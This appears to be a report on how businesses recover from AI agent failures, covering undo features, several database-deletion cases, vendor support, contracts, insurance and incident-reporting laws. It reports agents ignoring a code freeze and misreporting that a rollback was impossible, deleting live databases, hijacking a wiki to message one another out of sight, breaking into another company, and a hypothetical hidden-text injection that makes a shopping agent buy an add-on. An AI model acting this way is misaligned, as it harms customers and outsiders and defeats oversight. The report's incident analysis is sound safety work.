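Coding agents have some of the most developed undo features, perhaps because programmers already keep old versions of their files. Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code in September 2025. The software saves the files before the agent edits them, and the user can return the files, the conversation or both to an earlier point. At launch, checkpoints did not cover changes the agent made by running terminal commands, which is how an agent would usually delete a folder or a database.

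*MatOS* (2026) notes related features in two tools for building agents: LangGraph, a popular framework, recovers interrupted work from checkpoints, and DeepSeek Harness keeps a log that it only adds to, so that a developer can replay a run. These features help resume a task after a crash, but they do not bring back money or data that the agent has sent elsewhere.

Rubrik, a backup company, announced a broader product called Agent Rewind in August 2025. It links a record of an agent's actions to snapshots of the customer's files, databases and settings, so that staff can find and reverse the agent's changes. In principle, this is better than restoring everything to last night's copy. But there appears to be no public, independent test of how completely or quickly it works, and Agent Rewind would face the same difficulty with later changes.

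Prisma, which makes database software, has announced a service that will test a change on a copy of the live database, then take a backup immediately before making the real change. This backup would reduce the amount of recent work at risk from hours to minutes. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) described the service as coming soon.

Customers can test such features themselves without waiting for published tests. For example, they can create a trial database, let an agent delete it and time the restoration.

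### Four deletions

Four widely reported cases show how recovery works in practice, though not how often it works.

| Case | What was lost | What came back | How fast | What made recovery possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live records on 1,206 executives and over 1,196 companies | The database | No exact time published | Replit's rollback feature |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The live database and, apparently, its backups | All the data, according to Railway | More than 30 hours | Copies that Railway kept |
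| Developer's website, July 2026 | All 22 tables of a database | Most of the content | No exact time published | Backups and data in other places |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | A finished television season | Nothing from backup, though the raw footage survived | Premiere moved from November to 2027 | None, because the backup failed |

In the first case, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that its agent changed live systems despite a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he later found that it worked. In response, Replit's chief executive began to separate customers' test databases from their live ones automatically, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

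PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was also misled at first about whether its data could be recovered. A coding agent in Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database in nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder wrote that the backups were gone too and that the newest recoverable copy was three months old. But Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. On 27 April, the founder announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

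OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage, which may be too low. When PocketOS's founder wrote his post about the incident, more than 30 hours had passed and Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. He had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so almost all the lost time went on recovery rather than detection.

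Railway has since applied its 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface, the route the agent took, and to the backups themselves. The delay does not cover every kind of deletion. When docrocket-mad, another customer, asked for the same help that PocketOS had received, a reply on Railway's forum explained that the agent at PocketOS had deleted the whole storage volume. Docrocket-mad's volume was intact, but someone had deleted the tables inside it with a valid database command, which Railway could not reverse without backups that the customer had set up.

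The developer's loss in July was of this second kind. Claude Opus 5 was repairing the structure of a personal website's live database and ran a command that needs a disposable database to work in. The agent gave the command the live database's address, and the command wiped all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The agent noticed the damage within minutes and told the developer, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). The losses included user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The developer could recover much of this from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

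Madden argues that the database tools, including Prisma's own, are at fault in such cases. Older versions of Prisma suggested a complete reset when a problem occurred, and some error messages named the option for overriding a warning. Prisma's latest version has no reset command and does not need a disposable database. Removing a dangerous command is more reliable than warning an agent about it, although an agent with the database password can still delete tables directly.

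The role of AI in the television case is disputed. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company, Mastiff, gave an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the edited season. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors and a failed backup, but Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that TV4's programme director did not entirely rule out AI involvement. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* cites Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. Whatever deleted the files, a working backup would probably have saved most of that work. An organisation can test its backups by regularly restoring one.

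The developer of the underlying model did not restore the data in any of the four cases. The copies belonged to the platform, the hosting company or the customer. Model developers can make agents less likely to delete data, but recovery depends mainly on the companies that hold it. The Replit and PocketOS cases suggest that customers should ask those companies whether data can be recovered before accepting an agent's opinion that it is gone.

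### Does easy undo encourage carelessness?

One objection to these measures is that people who can easily undo an agent's mistakes will take less care to prevent them. They may give the agent wider powers or stop checking its work. The concern is reasonable, since undo is partly meant to reduce prior checks. Patil and colleagues present undo as a way for agents to work with limited human involvement.

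Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much more the shop uses its agent once it has rollback. Suppose that each year the agent causes ten recoverable failures costing $1,000 each and one leak costing $5,000, for a total of $15,000. A rollback feature that recovers 80% of the losses from the recoverable failures reduces the total to $7,000. If the shop then doubles its use of the agent, and failures and leaks double too, the total rises to $14,000, still slightly less than before rollback. If use triples, the total is $21,000, of which $15,000 comes from leaks that rollback can't undo.

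The shop may gain more from the extra use than it loses. But a leak also harms the customers whose information it exposes, and they have no say in how widely the shop uses its agent.

No published study appears to have measured whether rollback changes how people use agents. Some evidence suggests that people are careless even without it. Tom's Hardware reported that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who lost a live database and its snapshots to Claude Code, admitted he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself. When GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted users' files in July 2026, an OpenAI employee quoted by Willison (2026) said this mostly happened to people who had given the agent full access without the available protections. Withholding rollback from such people would probably make their losses worse without making them much more careful.

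False confidence is a more serious worry. Docrocket-mad told Railway that its post about PocketOS had arguably made Railway's protections for customers seem broader than they were. Vendors could reduce this risk by listing, next to the undo button, the actions it does not cover. They could also keep approval checks on those actions, even if rollback works well for everything else. The shop could then let its agent rewrite product descriptions unsupervised, while a person still approves any message that contains a customer's personal details.

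## What help do customers and affected outsiders get after a failure?

When an undo feature does not cover the damage, the customer needs help from someone with more access. PocketOS could not reach the copies of its database that Railway kept, so Railway's staff had to restore the data.

### What incident support consists of

Suppose the shop's owner discovers on a Saturday night that the refund agent has paid hundreds of people who returned nothing, and has overwritten some order records. Good incident support from the vendor would include:

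- an urgent contact, meaning a person who answers at that hour and can suspend the agent if the shop's own controls fail
- a severity scale, which ranks requests by seriousness and sets how soon staff will reply to each
- help reading the activity log, so that the shop can separate the wrong refunds from the right ones
- technical help with restoring the order records
- a warning to other shops that run the same version of the agent
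- a refund of fees, or compensation for the shop's losses

The warning mainly benefits other customers, so the shop has little reason to pay extra for it, and a vendor has to decide to provide it anyway.

AWS, Amazon's cloud hosting business, publishes response targets based on severity. Its staff aim to answer a general question within 24 hours, a report of an impaired system within 12 hours, of an impaired live system within 4 hours, and of a live system that is down within 1 hour. If the failed system is critical to the customer's business, they aim to reply within 5 to 30 minutes, depending on the support plan.

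This scale suits outages better than agent failures. A refund agent that runs normally but pays the wrong people is not "down", yet in the earlier examples it costs the shop $3,000 an hour, compared with $600 an hour when the shop is closed. Vendors could add a top category for agents that are still doing damage.

### What each kind of customer is promised

According to Anthropic's *How to get support*, free users get only help pages, an AI support bot, and staff help with deleting an account they can't delete themselves. Paying subscribers can get written help from staff. According to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*, its customers also start with a virtual assistant, and a person may join if the assistant can't solve the problem. Neither page gives a response time.

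Companies that sell hosting or business software are more specific. The table gives the target for a first reply in the most serious cases under AWS's published plans, Google Cloud's *Standard Support* and Salesforce's *Premier Success Plan*.

| Vendor | Without a paid support plan | Paid support | Fastest support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Documentation and customer service | 30 minutes, from $29 a month | 5 minutes, from $50,000 a month |
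| Google Cloud | Documentation, community forums and billing help | 1 hour, from $100 a month | 15 minutes, from $15,000 a month |
| Salesforce | Self-guided materials | 1 hour, for 30% of licence fees | 15 minutes |

The prices are minimums and rise with a customer's spending. AWS also promises only to make "every reasonable effort" to meet its fastest targets.

Google Cloud includes basic support with most editions of Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses, and aims to reply to technical requests within 8 hours. A shop that could not stop its refund agent would lose $24,000 in 8 hours.

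Even in a large firm, the person who notices a failure may not be able to reach a human at the AI company. Since 8 June 2026, only staff whom their employer has designated as contacts have been able to reach Anthropic's support team under its Enterprise plan, according to Anthropic's *Designate support contacts for human support*. By default, the firm's administrators and owners are contacts, and everyone else gets the AI bot. A firm whose agents run overnight should designate somebody who works overnight. Anthropic offers some Enterprise customers a faster route for critical outages, but it does not publish how much faster.

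The customer also has to supply evidence. OpenAI asks for the time of the problem, the steps that led to it and, for API customers, the identifiers of the requests involved. Without a good activity log, a shop may spend the first hours of the incident looking for these details instead of sending them within minutes.

### Response time and recovery time

Customers who get a quick reply from support may still wait a long time for a repair. In February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the database of an online course platform run by Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who later admitted he had relied on the agent too much. The database ran on AWS, and Grigorev told an interviewer in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that his plan did not allow him to open a technical support ticket.

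Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he bought a better AWS support plan at about midnight, an hour after the deletion, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account. Staff then spoke to him by phone for 40 to 60 minutes and passed the case to an internal team. The data came back about 24 hours after the deletion.

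Although this is only one case, it is good evidence that support can reduce a loss. Grigorev could not have restored the hidden snapshot himself, and he expected to lose the records of older courses permanently without it. His account describes help only from the hosting company, not from Anthropic, whose agent ran the command.

In this case, the wait for a reply, which is all a response target covers, made up only about 3% of the outage. At $600 an hour, a reply in 5 minutes instead of 40 would have saved a closed shop $350, while halving the 24-hour recovery would have saved $7,200. A faster reply is worth more while an agent is still running, and the customer also learns sooner whether to start rebuilding. But customers comparing support plans should ask how long restoration usually takes, since none of the plans in the table gives a target for it.

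Customers in similar trouble may also get different help. The PocketOS founder's post about his lost database drew more than 6.8 million views (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Another paying customer, docrocket-mad, received a forum reply that gave a technical reason for treating that case differently, and there is no evidence that publicity helped PocketOS get its data back. Still, a published rule about when staff will search for hidden copies would help customers who can't attract public attention.

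### What the contracts promise

The contracts leave most of the financial risk with the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for supervising its agents, for what the agents do and for any purchases the agents make. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user must raise the error with the bank or payment provider. That may be awkward because the user gave the agent permission to pay.

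Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) likewise make the user responsible for all of Claude's actions, and warn that those actions may not work as the user intended. Both companies also limit what they would owe a customer who won a claim against them. In the table, the individual has paid $20 a month for a year, and the business has paid $500 a month for a year.

| Contract | Limit on what the vendor would owe | In the example |
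|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Anthropic, individuals | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $120 |
| OpenAI, businesses | 12 months' payments | $6,000 |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' payments | $6,000 |

The first limit comes from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which do not apply in Europe. The others come from Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025, a summary of OpenAI's business terms by the contract tracker ConductAtlas, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Laws in some places override such limits, and large firms can sometimes negotiate their own.

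If the shop lost $33,000 in wrong refunds, as in the earlier example of slow detection, $6,000 would cover less than a fifth of the loss. The shop might not recover even that much. Under its business terms, Anthropic excludes lost data and lost revenue and supplies the service "as is", so the shop would first have to show that Anthropic owed it anything.

The contracts offer protection only against claims of intellectual property infringement. Anthropic will defend business customers who are sued for infringement over their permitted use of Claude, and the 12-month limit does not apply to this promise. Anthropic makes no similar promise for a stranger whose card the agent charged or whose files it deleted. OpenAI excludes trial versions of its products from any such protection, and companies often release new agent features as trials.

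Some customers must cover the vendor's costs from certain claims. Anthropic requires this of individual users for claims that arise from their use of Claude. Its business customers must do so only for claims about the data they supply or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's standard terms require only businesses and organisations to cover such costs.

Vendors have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. A company that charges $20 a month can't promise to replace any database its customers connect to an agent, and the customer knows better what the data is worth. Such limits are also common. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* counts similar clauses on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks. But the case is weaker when a vendor's own control fails, for example if the shop pressed "stop" and the agent carried on, because the shop could not have fully tested or repaired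 that control. Vendors could accept a higher limit for such failures without insuring customers against every mistake.

### Why affected outsiders are worse placed

A stranger whose card the shop's agent charged by mistake has no support plan or activity log, and she may take the charge for ordinary fraud. The Philadelphia police likewise did not know that an agent had sent them a false tip until Anthropic told them.

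An outsider who suspects that an agent harmed her still has to find out whose it was. The website where it acted may have recorded only an internet address, which many users can share. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that when people run agents on their own computers, no intermediary company can monitor them, so there may be no vendor with a record to search.

She then needs a way to contact the company. Anthropic's support instructions start with logging in to an account. People who can't log in can get help with deleting an account, exporting data or managing a subscription, none of which would help her. The page also lists contact points required by European, British and Australian law, but none for someone whose system an agent has damaged or whose money it has lost. *AI incident response plans*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says a company's plan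 for AI incidents should include a way to receive notices from affected third parties. A company could do this cheaply with a web form that needs no account and staff who can search activity logs.

The outsider does have one legal advantage. She never agreed to the limits in the contracts, so in principle she could claim her full loss from the shop or the vendor. But she would have to identify the right company, prove that it was at fault and pay a lawyer, which makes little sense for a $40 charge.

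### Identifiers for agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues propose shared systems that would make such cases easier to trace. They compare these systems to traffic lights and licence plates, which make roads safer regardless of each driver's skill.

An agent identifier would be a unique code for one running copy of an agent serving one user. It could link the copy to information such as which tools it may use and who has checked it. Existing login tokens work only within a single service, but an identifier could connect the same agent's actions on several websites. It could also connect an agent to the sub-agents it creates, so a website could block the agent causing harm without blocking every customer of the same vendor.

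The stranger could not work out from a code alone whom to hold responsible. Chan and colleagues therefore propose "identity binding", in which somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when someone has a good reason to ask, much as internet providers can identify a customer for a criminal investigation.

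For the mistaken charge, the process might work like this:

1. The shop registers with the intermediary, which checks that it is a real business.
2. The shop's agent attaches its identifier to each payment request.
3. The stranger disputes the charge, and her bank sends the identifier to the intermediary.
4. The intermediary tells the bank which shop is responsible, and the bank asks the shop to return the money.

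People harmed by an agent need a way to get a remedy, as well as the name of whoever is responsible. Chan and colleagues suggest standard ways for people to ask for an agent's action to be reversed. Two parties could also agree beforehand to cancel a deal if an independent judge found that one agent had manipulated the other. Merchants may resist because they can't plan their stock if orders keep being cancelled, and the paper suggests that governments might have to step in. US law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent card payments.

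Identifiers are weak in the most serious cases, because an agent that breaks into a system is unlikely to present one. OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts during the July incident, so identifiers based on those accounts would have pointed to the wrong people. Attackers could also steal identifiers. A certificate attached to an identifier is only as reliable as the organisation that issued it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

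By 2026, methods of establishing an agent's identity were converging but adoption was still partial, as the Singapore Consensus noted. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in 2025 with a digital signature on its requests to websites. A website can use the signature to confirm that the visitor is OpenAI's agent, but not to identify the user. An outsider can therefore tell which vendor to contact, which would be a large improvement if every vendor signed its agents' requests. It is unclear how many do. The number matters because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a rollback feature is useful even if few companies adopt it.

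Identity binding reduces privacy somewhat, because somebody has to collect and store the identities. A leak could expose users to harassment or discourage whistleblowers. Records of which websites an agent visits could also show attackers where to hide malicious instructions for it. Requiring identity binding would be sensible when an agent spends money or submits official forms, but not when it only reads public pages.

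### Insurance

Insurance could pay for losses that the contracts leave with customers, but most policies were not written with agents in mind. Cyber insurance typically covers investigation, data restoration, legal advice and lost business after a security breach, and many insurers supply incident responders. A shop might be able to use such a policy if a malicious email tricked its agent. But if the agent misread the shop's returns policy, there was no breach, so the insurer might refuse to pay or send responders.

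Liability insurance, which pays when a customer harms someone else, may exclude AI altogether. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Specialist cover is becoming available. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A buyer should check whether such a policy covers its own losses as well as claims by outsiders, and whether it includes help from incident responders.

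Faults in a widely used model are harder to insure than isolated mistakes. An insurer can spread the cost of one shop's fire over thousands of shops that did not burn, but if all those shops use the same model, a faulty update could lead to claims from all of them at once.

Chan and colleagues suggest that records of how often supervisors reject an agent's actions could help insurers set prices. They also think insurance terms can address the worry that easy rollback makes people careless. Suppose the shop has to pay the first $10,000 of any loss. If slow detection lets the loss reach $33,000, the insurer pays $23,000, but if fast detection keeps it to $6,000, the insurer pays nothing. The shop still has a reason to be careful, and the insurer has a strong reason to offer a discount to shops with good monitoring.

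Insurance for AI failures is so new that there is too little public claims data to tell how often insurers pay, how quickly they pay, or which failures cost them most.

### Does vendor support reduce losses?

Very little direct evidence shows whether vendor support reduces the losses from agent failures. Vendors mostly publish target response times rather than actual ones. Salesforce advertises a study it commissioned, in which its paid support shortened the time to resolve problems. However, the results describe a composite company based on interviews with customers, and the study was not about agent failures. Grigorev's case shows that support can recover data, but one case can't show how often this happens.

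A vendor could run a fairly inexpensive experiment to test whether customers fare better when their reports go straight to a trained responder. When a customer without priority support reported an urgent agent failure, software would randomly assign the report either to a responder or to the usual route, which starts with the AI bot. Nobody would get less help than they had paid for. An outside assessor who didn't know which route each report had taken would record how long the agent kept running, how much data and money the customer recovered, and the total loss after 30 days.

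Suppose a trial found that 60% of customers on the usual route recovered everything, compared with 75% of those who went straight to a responder. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large with 20 incidents in each group, but rarely with 200. A large vendor might collect enough incidents in a year, and smaller ones could pool theirs. The trial could also include reports from affected outsiders, whose losses no support plan now measures.

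## What do companies report about agent failures, and to whom?

Many outsiders learn that an agent harmed them only if a company tells them. Companies write four main kinds of report about agent failures, for different readers.

| Report | Reader | What the reader can do with it | What it needs to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Customers and outsiders affected | Change a password, dispute a charge, correct a record | What the agent did, when, and to which accounts |
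| Confidential report | A public authority | Check the company's response and compare it with other cases | Causes and planned repairs, including trade secrets where they matter |
| Shared report | Other AI companies | Search their own records for the same fault | Technical signs, such as the wording of a malicious email |
| Public postmortem | Anyone | Judge the company and avoid its mistakes | A full account of causes, delays and repairs |

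One event may call for all four, but the notice should usually go first, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed. A company that prepares a single document for everyone delays the notice until its engineers and lawyers have agreed on the rest of it.

Sharing among companies is probably the least developed of the four. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that organisations have no dedicated, secure system for exchanging detailed records such as an agent's reasoning. Anthropic learned of the July breach from OpenAI's public disclosure, so the disclosure served as a shared report. Cybersecurity has older arrangements for sharing information. For example, California pays for its public bodies to join a national centre that shares information about attacks, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's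 Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

### What investigators need to know

A report is more useful if it helps someone find the cause. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes instead of looking for one culprit. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three classes:

- **System factors** stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, the methods used to train it, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools.
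- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task. The request may be vague, a tool may have more access than the task needs, or a web page may contain false or malicious text.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in what the agent does. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly. The researchers use the term without assuming that agents think as people do.

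System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors by an agent, which lead to incidents. Even the developer may struggle to identify a system factor. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company later suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. Testing that explanation requires a record of what changed and when.

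To identify the causes of a failure, investigators need activity logs, documents about the system, and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a company should include in its report from what it should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Information | Put in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Extracts without personal details | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and anonymised identifiers |
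| System documents | The exact version, links to public documents, and settings that are not sensitive | Training records, a list of changes in each version, and a way to run the same version again |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, powers and access requirements | What the agent did with the tool, how it gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

This division answers part of the privacy objection to logging, because most readers never see the full log. But the company must still have the log when an investigator asks for it. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. If a customer's failure went unnoticed for 72 days, as the Philadelphia tip did, a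 log kept for 30 days would already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases.

### A tricked purchase

Suppose the online shop also has an agent that reorders stock. The agent visits a supplier's website to buy kettles, and the page contains a hidden instruction to add a $900 "priority handling pack" from another seller. The agent buys the pack with the shop's saved card. The table shows how the framework applies to this case.

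| Class of cause | What may have gone wrong | Evidence | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The vendor's filter missed the hidden text | The filter's log and the list of recent changes | The vendor improves the filter |
| Contextual | The page was malicious, and the card had no spending limit | The page as the agent received it, and the card's permissions | The shop sets a limit |
| Cognitive | The agent followed the seller's text as if the shop had written it | The agent's reasoning and actions | The developer trains the model to treat such text differently |

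A newspaper might report that hidden text tricked a shop's AI agent into spending $900. That report would be accurate and enough to warn other shops, but it would omit most of the evidence in the table. Readers could not tell which version of the agent was involved, whether a recent update had weakened the filter, or what was in the shopping basket before the agent read the page.

The report would also leave open the more difficult question of whether the agent mistook the hidden text for an instruction from the shop, or recognised that it came from a stranger and obeyed anyway. Clearer labels on outside text might solve the first problem but would do little about the second. The agent's written reasoning might show which happened, though Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always match how a model reached its decision.

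The framework is a sensible checklist, and it shows that several parties can each repair something. But the paper only illustrates it with cases and does not test whether investigators who use it find causes faster or agree more often. Agreement may be hard to reach, because experts who labelled the Who&When failures were often unsure which step was to blame.

### What the law requires

Three US states and the European Union now have laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents. The US laws apply to "frontier" developers, those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. A voluntary code of practice gives these providers one way to show that they comply.

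| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models developed or operated at least partly in New York | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
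| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same | The same | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office |
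| Made public | Yearly anonymised summary, from January 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary, from January 2028 | Yearly anonymised summary, the first by January 2029 | No comparable summary so far |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the limit on the reach of New York's rules.

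The EU code sets deadlines by type of harm, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must also send updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The state laws also let developers amend an early report. Updates and amendments are good because first explanations are often wrong. Anthropic's view of its July incidents, for example, changed within two months.

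The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from discovery. Illinois's 72 hours run from when the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody there has yet concluded that it has. New York's rule is similar. A company whose on-call staff had the facts but dismissed the alarm could already be late in those two states. No reporting deadline makes up for slow detection, as the Philadelphia case showed.

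The AI Act has a separate reporting duty, in Article 73, for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Companies usually have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and less for deaths and the most serious disruptions, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The law firm Freshfields explains that, before telling the authorities, a company must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Engineers who want to patch a faulty agent at once should save the old version and the logs first. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

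### Which failures fall outside these laws?

Most of the failures described so far would not trigger a report in the United States. The three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
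3. Developers lose control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. About 30,000 shops would each have to lose $33,000 to reach that sum. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A date-reading fault that caused a billion dollars in mistaken refunds would therefore probably not qualify.

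The European reporting requirement covers much more, but its limits are less clear. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident. The table gives a plausible reading of how the laws, if all were in force, would treat five failures.

| Failure | US state laws | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| A shop loses $33,000 in wrong refunds | No report | Probably none, unless this is "serious" harm to property |
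| An agent deletes a company's database, as at PocketOS | No report | Possibly, as serious harm to property |
| An agent sends police a false tip | No report | Unclear |
| Agents take over a disused website, with no proven damage | Only if this meets the deception test | No clear deadline |
| Agents break into another company, as at Hugging Face | Only if this meets the deception test | 5 days, if the Act covers the model |

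The last row matters most. The Hugging Face breach was one of the most serious agent failures of 2026, yet nobody died or was injured. The false records some agents created might meet California's deception test, but a company could reasonably argue that the records did not show a greater catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report in California, because the state exempts these reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, the state will instead share the reports' contents with legislators and the governor, possibly with parts removed.

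European law may have a different gap, for unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act begin when a company places a model on the market, and that OpenAI said an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the breach. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Leaving out unreleased models would be hard to defend, because they can do as much damage to outsiders as released ones and may have fewer safeguards.

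All these regimes place the duty to report on the model developer. Under the state laws, a vendor that builds an agent on someone else's model has no duty to report a failure, and the developer may never hear about it. The EU code partly addresses this. It expects developers to look for incidents in the news, research and incident databases, and to give users, other companies and third parties a clear way to report them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

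The state reporting rules also do not require a developer to tell the person harmed. Someone whose order an agent cancelled by mistake, for example, would gain nothing directly from a confidential report to an emergency office. Other laws may require developers to tell the people harmed, such as when personal data leaks, and US officials said in October that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties.

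### How many reports have authorities received?

There are almost no public figures on the incidents companies report. California's reporting portal gives no count. The state's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, which shows nothing filed yet. New York and Illinois have not started collecting reports under their laws. If a developer reported an incident to Illinois in January 2027, the public might not see it until two years later, and then only as part of an anonymised total.

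The public record in Europe contains one confirmed report. It concerns a disused German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents took over for two months in spring 2026, writing about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. The Next Web calls it the first serious incident report of the new enforcement period. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it, so outsiders can't judge whether the company met the standard of "without undue delay".

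Authorities also receive information informally. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their cybersecurity incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office later judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. This suggests that voluntary disclosure, even when prompt, may leave out what a regulator needs. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine companies for supplying incomplete information, which gives them more reason to answer its requests fully.

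### What incident databases count

People who want to know how often agents fail are more likely to turn to a public database. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from the public and has editors review them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find cases in the news. Ezell and colleagues note that both draw their cases from news articles and that neither systematically collects activity logs, system details or information about tools.

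The number of entries in a database built from press reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them journalists cover. Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents in one year and the press reports 2% of them, giving 20 entries. The next year agents cause 800 incidents, but after a famous breach the press reports 5%, giving 40 entries. The count has doubled although incidents have fallen by a fifth. The count can also fall while incidents rise, if journalists lose interest.

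The coverage is also uneven, because reporters are more likely to cover an agent that deletes data in nine seconds and then apologizes than a failure that costs a thousand shops $40 each. Mistakes in early news reports can enter the databases too. For example, the OECD's entry on PocketOS probably understates how long the outage lasted.

News-based records also limit what anyone can conclude about causes. Ezell and colleagues cite earlier research on two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. In one, the vehicle braked unexpectedly, and in the other, it misidentified a stop sign. A database could classify both as collisions with similar injuries and technical causes, so an engineer would not learn that the two faults needed different repairs.

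The databases are still useful because they cover every company, include cases that the companies would have preferred not to publicise, and can be read by anybody. They are good evidence that a type of failure happens, and a company can use them to decide what to look for in its own records, but they don't reliably show how often the failure happens or whether it is becoming more common.

### Was AI the cause of Amazon's outages?

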